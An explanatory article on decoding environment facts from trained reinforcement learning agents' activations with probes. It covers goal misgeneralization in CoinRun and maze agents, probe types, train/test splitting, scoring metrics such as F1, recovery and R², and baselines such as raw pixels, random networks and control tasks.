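# Decoding environment state from the activations of trained reinforcement learning agents

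## What is decoded from a trained agent, and what question does it answer?

In reinforcement learning, a neural network called the agent chooses actions in an environment, and training makes actions that led to reward more likely. Decoding environment state from a trained agent means training a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some fact about the environment from the numbers the agent computes internally. The fact might be where the cheese is in a maze or whether a chess king is safe. Researchers use this method to find out what information about the environment the agent encodes, because its actions often leave that unclear.

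The standard example is the video game CoinRun, in which the player runs from left to right, dodges enemies and other hazards, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin placed at random in an accessible spot. The agent still navigated competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

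At least four explanations fit a missed coin:

1. The agent did not detect the coin. The image contained it, but nothing in the network's internal numbers marked its presence or position.
2. The agent detected the coin, but the information did not reach the action. One part of the network registered the coin, and the computation that picks actions took no account of it.
3. The agent detected the coin and was not seeking it. The coin's position was available when the network picked an action, and the agent was heading for something else, such as the right-hand end of the level.
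4. The agent sought the coin and could not reach it. It made for the coin and then mistimed a jump or got stuck.

"Detect" and "seek" are shorthand here and imply no awareness. An agent detects a coin if its activations carry information about the coin, and it seeks the coin if its actions tend to bring it there wherever the coin lies. The hardest cases to tell apart are an agent whose information about the coin never affects its actions and an agent that uses the information for something other than seeking the coin, because the two could look much the same on screen. For example, one network might lose the information halfway through, while another might use the coin's position to jump over the coin as it would over a box.

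Langosco and colleagues say that such an agent might not recognize a coin that has moved. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tentatively suggest the same in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, based on indirect evidence.

### What behavior leaves open

Watching the agent does settle some cases. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe a trained agent that jumps forever against the right-hand wall while the coin is in view behind it. This behavior is hard to reconcile with an agent that is trying to reach the coin but can't. Counting coins is less informative. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with moved coins, but a crude policy that cycles at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the path of an agent moving right.

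An agent can also earn reward without seeing the level. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained policies with the observations masked out, to measure the score achievable in each game without them. On the hard setting, these policies scored about 5 out of 10 in CoinRun and 4 out of 10 in a maze game.

Good performance in training is also a poor guide to an agent's goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one whose optimal behavior is similar to the true goal's in most training situations but very different in some new ones. For a mouse whose cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". The paper calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the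 proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so even perfect play on such levels can't show which goal the agent learned. Moving the cheese can show which goal the mouse follows, but if it runs to the empty corner, we still can't tell whether it registered the cheese elsewhere.

Collecting more behavioral data does not resolve whether an agent can detect an object it rarely reaches. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes of up to 200 steps for each pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the held-out pairs, which is good evidence that agents have stable preferences in a behavioral sense. But an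 object could rank near the bottom either because the agent cannot detect it or because the agent detects it and passes it up.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behavior, is underspecified even when the observer knows how the environment works. Inferring an agent's beliefs as well would be harder still. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out that a person with an ordinary goal may act oddly because of mistaken beliefs about what the controls do. If the observer is free to adjust the beliefs, the same actions will fit several goals. Evidence from inside the network can limit which beliefs the observer may assume.

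### The parts of an agent

At each time step the agent receives an observation, which in CoinRun is a 64-by-64-pixel color image. The environment state is the true configuration recorded by the simulator, including anything off screen. The network turns the observation into activations, the numbers in its internal layers, and uses them to compute two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each available action, and the agent samples its next action from those probabilities. The value estimate predicts future reward. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that the coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, so the value estimate amounts to a time-discounted probability of finishing the level.

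The agents of Langosco and colleagues compute both the policy and the value estimate from one shared convolutional network. Information in that network can therefore affect the value estimate without affecting which action the agent chooses.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, whose positions correspond to positions in the image. If a channel in a maze agent responds to cheese, its most active position shows roughly where the cheese is. Some agents also have a recurrent state, which consists of activations that carry over from one time step to the next and serve as memory. The CoinRun agents in Langosco et al. and Hilton et al. have no recurrent state, so each action depends only on the current image.

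Most of these agents learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent plays episodes in batches. After each batch, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the value estimate predicted, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

After training, researchers freeze the agent, let it play, and record its activations along with the true value of the fact they want to decode, which the simulator provides. They train a probe to predict the fact from the activations on part of this record and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses only a weighted sum of the activations. *CORA* (2026), for instance, trains a linear classifier on 80% of the samples to predict an agent's target object from its final hidden state, and tests it on the remaining 20%. A fact is decodable if the probe predicts it on held-out data better than stated baselines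 do, such as always giving the most common answer, but this does not show that the agent uses the fact.

So a probe gives the most direct evidence about whether the agent detected the coin, and much weaker evidence about the other three explanations. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) calls it a perception gap when the network could encode a fact but the trained agent does not, and a planning gap when the fact is decodable but performance is still poor. A planning gap might mean that the information did not influence the action, that the agent was pursuing something else, or that it lacked the skill. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which asks AI models factual questions during a task, similarly warns that correct answers followed by a wrong action do not show that the model failed only at deciding what to do. Separating these explanations requires changing the activations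 and watching the behavior.

### Where researchers run these tests

Much of the work uses Procgen, a suite of 16 games from Cobbe and colleagues that includes Maze, Heist and CoinRun. A program generates each level, so an agent cannot rely on memorized routes. In Maze, a mouse must find the only piece of cheese. In Heist, a thief must collect colored keys and open the matching locks to reach a gem.

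Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a careless push may make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies linear probes to a Sokoban agent's recurrent state at each square to predict which way the agent will push a box off that square. In chess, the networks studied learn by playing against themselves, and researchers can look for many human chess concepts in their activations. In 3D navigation, the agent moves through a simulated space, often seeing only part of it, and researchers try to decode where the agent and its goal are.

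### Goal misgeneralization

The coin example is a case of goal misgeneralization, one of two ways an agent can fail out of distribution, that is, in situations of a kind that did not occur in training. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but earns little reward because it appears to optimize something other than the reward it was trained on. Langosco and colleagues call the trained reward the intended objective and the apparent one the behavioral objective. In the other kind of failure, capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their slides by altering the contrast of the images the agent receives.

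They also give a formal version, which compares two accounts of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The left-hand sum is the probability of the trajectory if it comes from something pursuing a reward function $R$, averaged over candidate reward functions with prior weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$. The right-hand sum is the corresponding average for "devices" $d$, which are policies that need not be optimizing anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

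On artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path taking the shortest route to the goal's former position was goal-directed. It gave 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it happened to cross a memorized route. Because the calculation uses only the path, it would give the same result whether or not the agent registered the goal's new position.

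In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count an agent as capable if it would need only a little further training to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They do not require the agent to have any internal representation of a goal.

Their main example is an agent in a 3D world that must visit colored spheres in the right order, and that learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and accumulated negative reward. That reward was part of the agent's observation, but we can't tell from its behavior whether the network encoded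 the reward but didn't use it, or never encoded it.

The division between capability and goal failures therefore classifies behavior, and it does not line up with the four explanations. A flipped image and an unrecognized coin are both perception problems, but the flipped image produces a capability failure, while Langosco and colleagues count the unrecognized coin as goal misgeneralization because the agent still runs expertly to the end of the level. Under the added condition of Shah and colleagues, the coin case is less clear and presumably depends on how much retraining the network would need before it could pick out the coin. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the division as a sensible abstraction for describing behavior, but argues that a single internal fault, a wrong estimate of whether a target is reachable, can contribute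 to both kinds of failure.

### Visible and hidden facts

The meaning of a probe result depends on whether the observation already contained the decoded fact. In ordinary Procgen Maze, the image shows the whole maze, including the cheese, so a probe that decodes the cheese's location from the activations shows that the network has kept this information, perhaps in a more usable form. A failed probe can be more informative in this case. If a capable probe cannot decode the location, the network has probably discarded it, although it may have stored it in a form that the probe cannot read.

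Cobbe and colleagues also built a variant of Maze with larger worlds, in which the agent sees only a small patch around itself. The cheese is out of view for most of an episode, so the agent has to remember or infer its location. A successful probe is therefore stronger evidence than in the original Maze that the network has computed or stored the location, provided that nothing else in view reveals it. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the network ignores the location, since the agent may not have come across the cheese yet.

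The activations of an agent without memory can encode a hidden fact only if the current image hints at it. Hilton and colleagues traced one CoinRun failure to a moving enemy that briefly covered a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. By the time the saw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it. For such an agent, it makes sense to ask whether it detected the coin only when the coin was on screen. Designers can also make a hidden fact visible. The original CoinRun paints the agent's velocity into a corner of each image, because a single frame would not otherwise show it.

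Allchin's test tasks isolate the case where the state is hidden. In one task, the agent sees a stream of 0s and 1s, chooses some of the symbols itself, and earns a reward if the number of 1s ends up even. No single observation shows whether the running count is odd or even, but the symbols seen so far always determine it. Allchin first checked that a recurrent network of the same type could learn to track this when trained directly on the answer, and it did, with an accuracy of 1.00. If a probe then fails on the reward-trained agent, missing information and the choice of architecture are unlikely explanations.

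Sokoban and chess fall in between. The network's input includes the whole board, but the network has to compute from it which way the agent will push a box ten moves from now, or whether a king is safe. Researchers must compare a probe that decodes such information from the activations with one trained on the board itself.

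## How is a probe trained and scored on a reinforcement learning agent?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent in a 16 by 16 maze encodes where the cheese is. As the agent plays, the researcher records the activations of a chosen layer and the cheese's true position, then trains a probe on these pairs. The agent's weights stay frozen throughout. If the probe's errors could change them, training the probe would also teach the agent to encode the cheese's position, and we could no longer tell what the agent had learned from reward.

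Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, applied this method to image encoders for 22 Atari games. The games do not output the positions of the ball or the enemies, so the researchers used annotated source code to find which of the console's 128 bytes of memory held each fact. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others. They dropped facts that hardly varied, because a probe can score well on those by always giving the same answer.

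Researchers can assign some labels only after an episode ends, such as the direction in which a Sokoban agent will next push a box off a given square. They play the episode to its end and then fill in the labels for the earlier steps. Other labels, such as whether a reward arrived in a given state, don't require access to the simulator's memory. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) probed for this reward label in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, and scores on the task correlated with how well agents later learned to play from the same features.

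### Choosing the layer and the time step

How well a probe can decode a fact can vary sharply from one layer to the next. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, networks that learn to predict an environment's next observations. In one, linear probes for the ball's horizontal position in the game Breakout did worse than a constant guess in the early layers and best in the compressed middle layer. Researchers therefore often fit a separate probe to each layer. If they report only the best layer, they should pick it on one set of episodes and score it on another, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

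When an agent misses a coin, the late layers matter most. If a probe can decode the coin from an early layer but not from the layer that feeds the policy output, the network may have discarded the information or just re-encoded it in a form the probe can't read.

In an agent with memory, the time step also matters, because a probe that fails at step 2 of an episode might succeed at step 8. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) left out the first five steps of each episode because the agent's plan was still forming. The Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* runs its recurrent layers three times per move, and the main probes read the activations after the third pass.

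### Fitting the probe

Write $h$ for the list of activations saved at one step. If the fact is a category with $K$ possible values, such as whether the target object is a ball or a key, a linear classifier computes

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h+b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{w_j\cdot h+b_j}}$$

Row $w_k$ of the matrix $W$ holds one weight per activation, so $w_k\cdot h+b_k$ is a weighted sum that measures the evidence for value $k$. The softmax turns the $K$ sums into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct value $y$ by minimizing the average of $-\log \hat p_y$.

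If the fact is a position, ridge regression can predict the coordinates directly. With $y_i$ standing for the cheese's column and row in sample $i$, it chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimize

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i-(Wh_i+b)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalizes large weights with strength $\lambda$. Without the penalty, a probe with hundreds of correlated inputs can fit chance patterns in the training data. With too few samples, the penalty can outweigh the squared error. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes this happening to a small probe that ran during a world model's training, and it recommends stating the protocol with any comparison of probe scores.

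Regression and classification probes can give different predictions from the same activations. If the activations leave two squares equally likely, a probe that minimizes squared error predicts the midpoint between them, which may be inside a wall. A classifier over squares would give each of the two half the probability.

### One probe for the layer or one for each square

A whole-layer probe takes every activation in the layer as input, while a per-square probe takes only the activations at one grid position and uses the same weights at every position. The Sokoban agent has 32 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, and the box label has five values (four directions and "never"). A "1x1" probe, which covers a single position, therefore needs 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A "3x3" probe also covers the eight neighboring positions and needs 1,440. A whole-layer probe with five outputs needs 10,240, and it would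 need 64 times as many to label every square.

A small probe has less capacity to memorize, and each recorded board gives it 64 training examples, although these are not independent. Using a small probe also shows where the agent stores the information. If widening the probe from 1x1 to 3x3 hardly improves its score, the information is already available at the matching position. Even a 1x1 probe can detect a box several squares away, because earlier convolutions mix information from the surrounding squares into the activations at each position.

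A per-square probe relies on the layer being laid out like the board. It will miss a fact about a square if the agent stores it at another position, and it can't work once the network has flattened its grid into a single list. It also doesn't suit facts about the whole board, such as which box the agent will move next. Taufeeque and colleagues used both per-square probes, with 192 inputs per square from three layers together, and whole-layer probes, with 6,400 inputs from one layer.

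### Linear or multilayer

A multilayer probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, and it can decode information that a linear probe misses. In one late layer of a world model, Zhang scored 0.91 for the ball's position with a multilayer probe and −0.27 with a linear one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. With the linear probe alone, the layer would have seemed to no longer encode the ball's position. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for maps of a grid world. Linear probes classified only 39.1% of the cells correctly, and because multilayer probes did better, the paper concludes that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

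The drawback is that a stronger probe can compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the agent's activations. A large enough network could learn to find the cheese from the raw image alone. A successful linear probe is therefore better evidence that the activations encode the fact in a form the agent's later layers could easily use, while a failed multilayer probe is better evidence that the fact is missing. It makes sense to fit both, though their scores are often close. In the reproduction study mentioned above, the linear probe scored 0.9977 for an agent's position and the multilayer probe scored 0.9994.

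### Whose play to record

Data from the agent's own play (on-policy data) cover the situations in which the agent makes decisions. But a trained agent tends to stay in a limited range of situations, which can make a fact easier to guess. Allchin tested this on the hidden-state tasks, including one in which the agent has to track a remainder after division by 5. When Allchin probed the same frozen networks on random play instead of their own, the probe's recovery (a score defined below) fell from 0.48 to 0.26.

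Random play (off-policy data) covers the possible states more evenly, but it can take the agent into situations it would never reach on its own, where its activations may be unusual. Anand and colleagues collected data from both random play and a trained agent, and had the trained agent act at random with probability 0.2 at each step to add variety. Probing for the agent's future moves makes sense only on data from its own play. When probing for the cheese's position, a good compromise is to let the agent play normally in mazes where the researcher has placed the cheese at random.

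Selecting episodes by outcome also changes the result. *ALER* (2026) describes an agent with memory that sees a cue and later has to take the correct turn at a junction. A probe on its recurrent state decoded the correct turn with a score of 0.70 over all episodes and 0.87 when the researchers fitted and tested it only on successful ones. Explaining a missed coin requires the failed episodes, so researchers should report them separately rather than filter them out.

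### Splitting by episode

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical. If a researcher assigns frames to the training and test sets at random, most test frames will have a near-copy in the training set, and the probe can score well by memorizing.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, encountered this problem with world models that encode one still image at a time. Their images had no motion blur, so a single image contained no information about velocity, and a probe should not have been able to decode it. Yet a velocity probe scored about 0.86 out of 1 when the data was split by frame. With a split by whole episodes, velocity probes on four benchmarks scored at or below chance, while position probes still worked well.

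The effect of leakage is not always so large. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), the median score was 0.986 with a random split and 0.976 when the test data came from a different sequence. Leakage can even lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. Accuracy was 0.244, well below chance, when a pair could be split between the training and test sets, and 0.56 when both texts were kept in the same set. The same problem would arise if a researcher made two copies of each maze with the cheese in different places.

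Even splitting by episode is not enough if the same level appears in several episodes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by drawing 3,000 training episodes and 1,000 test episodes from separate sets of levels. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, decoded a foraging agent's past and future positions from its recurrent state. They trained the decoder on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the last 25%, which shows that it still works later in the same arenas but not that it would work in a new one. Taufeeque and colleagues held out 20% of time steps for validation, so steps from one episode could end up in both the training and validation sets, and their scores may be somewhat too high.

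The number of independent samples is also closer to the number of episodes than to the number of frames. *CORA* takes one sample from each of 1,000 environments, which leaves 200 for testing. With 200 test samples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points. The study probes five separately trained agents, which gives some idea of whether the result depends on one lucky training run. Refitting the probe five times on one agent, as in the Sokoban study, shows only how stable the probe is.

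### Reading the scores

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be badly misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. One of the 256 squares in our maze holds the cheese. A probe that outputs "no cheese" for every square never finds the cheese, but it is right on 255 squares, which gives it an accuracy of 99.6%.

The F1 score deals with this by combining precision and recall. Precision ($P$) is the share of squares marked "cheese" that hold cheese, and recall ($R$) is the share of cheese squares that the probe marks "cheese". F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here "cheese" and "no cheese", so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

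Allchin uses another correction, called recovery:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{majority}}{1-\text{majority}}$$

"Majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If the majority rate is 0.60 and the probe's accuracy is 0.90, the probe has improved on the majority rate by 0.30 out of a possible 0.40, so recovery is 0.75. If the majority rate were 0.85, the same probe accuracy would give a recovery of only 0.33.

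The table applies these scores to three imaginary probes in the cheese maze.

| What the probe marks in every maze | Accuracy | F1 for "cheese" | Macro F1 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.996 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The cheese and one wrong square | 0.996 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Only the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two probes have the same accuracy and recovery, although the second finds the cheese every time. Recovery works better when the classes are more balanced, as in Allchin's tasks. Allchin also reports balanced accuracy, which is the average recall over all classes.

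Macro F1 must also be compared with a baseline, since the useless probe in the first row gets 0.50. With five classes, a probe that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.20. In Sokoban, a 1x1 probe that received only the raw board had an F1 of 0.90 for squares the agent would never step onto again, but 0.00 for three of the four directions from which the agent might step onto a square. Its macro F1 was about 0.23.

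Recall alone can mislead in the opposite direction, because a probe that marks every square as cheese has perfect recall. The study of language model agents cited above reports recall of 83–99% for goal cells, but it also measures the distance from the decoded goal to the true one, which averages less than two steps even on 15-by-15 grids.

For coordinates, the usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average position. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that does as well as that guess, and negative for one that does worse. All the world model probe scores above are $R^2$ values.

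A probe with a high $R^2$ can still make errors that matter. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 16 columns, an $R^2$ of 0.90 means a typical error of about one and a half squares, which is enough to place the decoded position in the wrong corridor. So it helps to also report the error in natural units. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports errors in degrees and centimeters, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare their position error with a baseline built from the agent's average displacement.

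### Readouts that need no trained probe

Researchers can also look for facts without training a probe. The simplest method is to display each channel as an image next to the maze and look for one that is active at the cheese's location. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found channels in a Sokoban agent's recurrent state that hold its future moves. This method will miss a fact spread over many channels, none of which looks meaningful alone. It can also produce false positives, because a few out of hundreds of channels will match the cheese's location by chance in a handful of mazes. Checking the chosen channel on new mazes guards against this.

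A second method compares activations on two inputs that differ in one fact, for example the same maze with the cheese in two places. If a layer's activations are identical for both, no probe on that layer can tell the two mazes apart. In their velocity study, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of scenes that had opposite velocities but produced identical still images, so an encoder that received a single image had to return the same activations for both scenes.

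A difference in activations is harder to interpret because moving the cheese changes both some pixels and the shortest path, and the layer may be responding to either. A single pair also doesn't show whether the network encodes position consistently across mazes.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) looks for groups of channels that tend to be active together. The researcher puts the activations in a table $A$ with a row for each grid position and a column for each channel, and approximates it as

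$$A\approx SF,\qquad S\ge 0,\quad F\ge 0$$

Each row of $F$ describes one group of channels, and the matching column of $S$ gives that group's strength at every position, so the researcher can draw the strengths as a map. The method requires non-negative activations, and the researcher has to choose the number of groups. With few groups, the factorization mostly captures whatever accounts for most of the activity, such as walls and corridors. Leaving out a piece of cheese on one square adds little to the total error, so NMF may omit it even if the agent relies on it. Anand and colleagues saw a related problem in models trained to reconstruct whole images, which captured small objects poorly, probably because a few wrong pixels added little to the error.

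Sparse autoencoders go the other way and use more features than the layer has activations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the reasoning: a policy represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several quantities. The autoencoder is a separate network that turns the activations $h$ into a longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$. A typical version minimizes

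$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\quad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries of $z$ nonzero. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, tracks one quantity, such as whether there is cheese to the left.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores a feature by its precision, which is how often a human-defined concept holds when the feature is active. A feature with perfect precision could still be active in only a few of the cases where the concept holds, so recall also matters.

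Evidence is mixed on how well sparse autoencoders suit reinforcement learning agents. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, found several readable features in a network trained on a simple task, along with many dead features that never became active. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that a robot policy's features will separate cleanly. If no feature responds to the cheese, a researcher should still train a probe for it before concluding that the agent doesn't encode it.

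## Does a successful probe show that the agent has computed the fact?

A successful probe does not by itself show that the agent has computed the fact. The image of a maze already contains the cheese's position, so a layer that preserves all the information in the image contains it too, whatever the agent has learned. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) describes linear probes on a Procgen Maze agent that had to tell whether there was cheese at one particular square, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. The F1 score was already 99.88% after the first convolution, when the network has barely begun to process the image.

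Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

Information theory makes the difficulty precise. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the amount by which $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for an observer with unlimited computing power. If the agent computes its activations $h$ from the image $X$ alone, the data-processing inequality says that

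$$I(Y;h)\le I(Y;X)$$

By this measure, no layer can be more informative about the cheese than the image itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) accept this limit in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They see no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it, so they recommend using the best-performing probe available. They also conclude that probing in this sense may not be well founded, and that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

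### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. Their example is an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text does, but only the decrypted text is of any use to a reader without the key. They therefore fix a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes, and define

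$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set $\mathcal V$ can reach when it receives $X$, and $\varnothing$ means it receives nothing. Usable information is the reduction in loss that $X$ makes possible. It equals mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear regressions with fixed noise, usable information equals $R^2$ times the variance of $Y$, so an ordinary probe score estimates it.

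Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Suppose the label is the first step of the shortest path from the mouse to the cheese, and the four directions are equally likely. With no input, the best possible loss is 2 bits. If linear probes reach a loss of 1.9 bits on the raw image and 0.4 bits on a late layer, usable information has risen from 0.1 to 1.6 bits, so the layers in between must have done some of the computation.

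Restricting the probe thus tests how accessible a fact is rather than whether it is present. The result depends on the kind of probe and on how much computation is needed to extract the fact from the observation. Cheese has a distinctive color, so a linear probe may well find it in the pixels without using the agent's activations.

### Raw input and untrained networks

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of work on language models, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. We can't tell without a comparison. The most direct one is to train the same probe on the raw input, which shows whether the fact was just as easy to read before the network processed that input.

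Zhang ran this comparison for the two world models in the Breakout study. Probes on raw pixels and probes on the world models both scored above 0.99 for the paddle's position and the game score, so high scores on these facts are no evidence of learning. For the ball's horizontal position, probes on raw pixels scored −1.31, while the best linear probes on the two models scored 0.85 and 0.81. This is better evidence, but a score so far below 0 suggests that the pixel probe overfit. Zhang used the same penalty on large weights for every input, and a penalty tuned to the pixels might have narrowed the gap.

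Subtracting the probe score for the pixels from the probe score for a layer can mislead, because the layer may add information while losing some that the pixels provided. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by comparing probe performance on the baseline and the layer's activations together with performance when zeros replace those activations. The difference measures what the layer adds to the baseline.

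Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg tested this on a network that learned to pool the results of simulated studies. On data unlike its training data, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so $U$ rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The lower $R^2$ therefore did not indicate a worse representation. $R^2$ could also fall for this reason when researchers move an agent to unfamiliar levels where a fact is harder to infer from the image. Garg also reexamined four influential probing studies of language models, using a floor computed from the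 input text. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

Another baseline is an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. It tests whether the architecture alone makes the fact readable. Random convolutional filters preserve much of an image's layout, and spatial codes like those of navigation agents can appear without training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible findings on random networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

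A probe does not always score better on a trained network than on an untrained one. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) trained recurrent world models with an extra loss that rewarded linear decodability of some features. Features left out of this loss became more decodable than in an untrained network only at one strong setting of the loss.

Random networks and raw pixels are both worth using as baselines. In Zhang's study, the random network scored −1.14 for the paddle, while raw pixels scored over 0.99. If the random network had been the only baseline, the world models would have seemed to learn something that a probe could already read from the image.

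### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels removes their relationship to the activations, so a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on held-out data. If it does better, something is wrong with the evaluation.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* uses a variant to put errors on a common scale. A control probe receives the simulator's true state and trains on shuffled targets, so it can learn little more than a typical value for each quantity. Measured against the true values, the errors of probes on the world models were mostly 0–7% of the control's for positions and 3–22% for velocities. These results are for world models and aren't direct evidence about policies. Because the control never receives a world model's activations, it can't show whether the main probes memorized something or whether the positions were already easy to read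 from the image.

Control tasks are a more demanding test because their labels are random but predictable. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. Most words in the held-out text also occur in the training text, so a probe can do well by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the representation.

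In the maze, if the real label is the first step toward the cheese, the control task could assign a random direction to each square and use that direction as the label whenever the cheese is on that square. If the probe scores 90% on this task, then 95% on the real label is poor evidence that the agent has computed a path.

Selectivity can also guide probe design. Shrinking a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which penalizes complicated probes without the need to tune their size.

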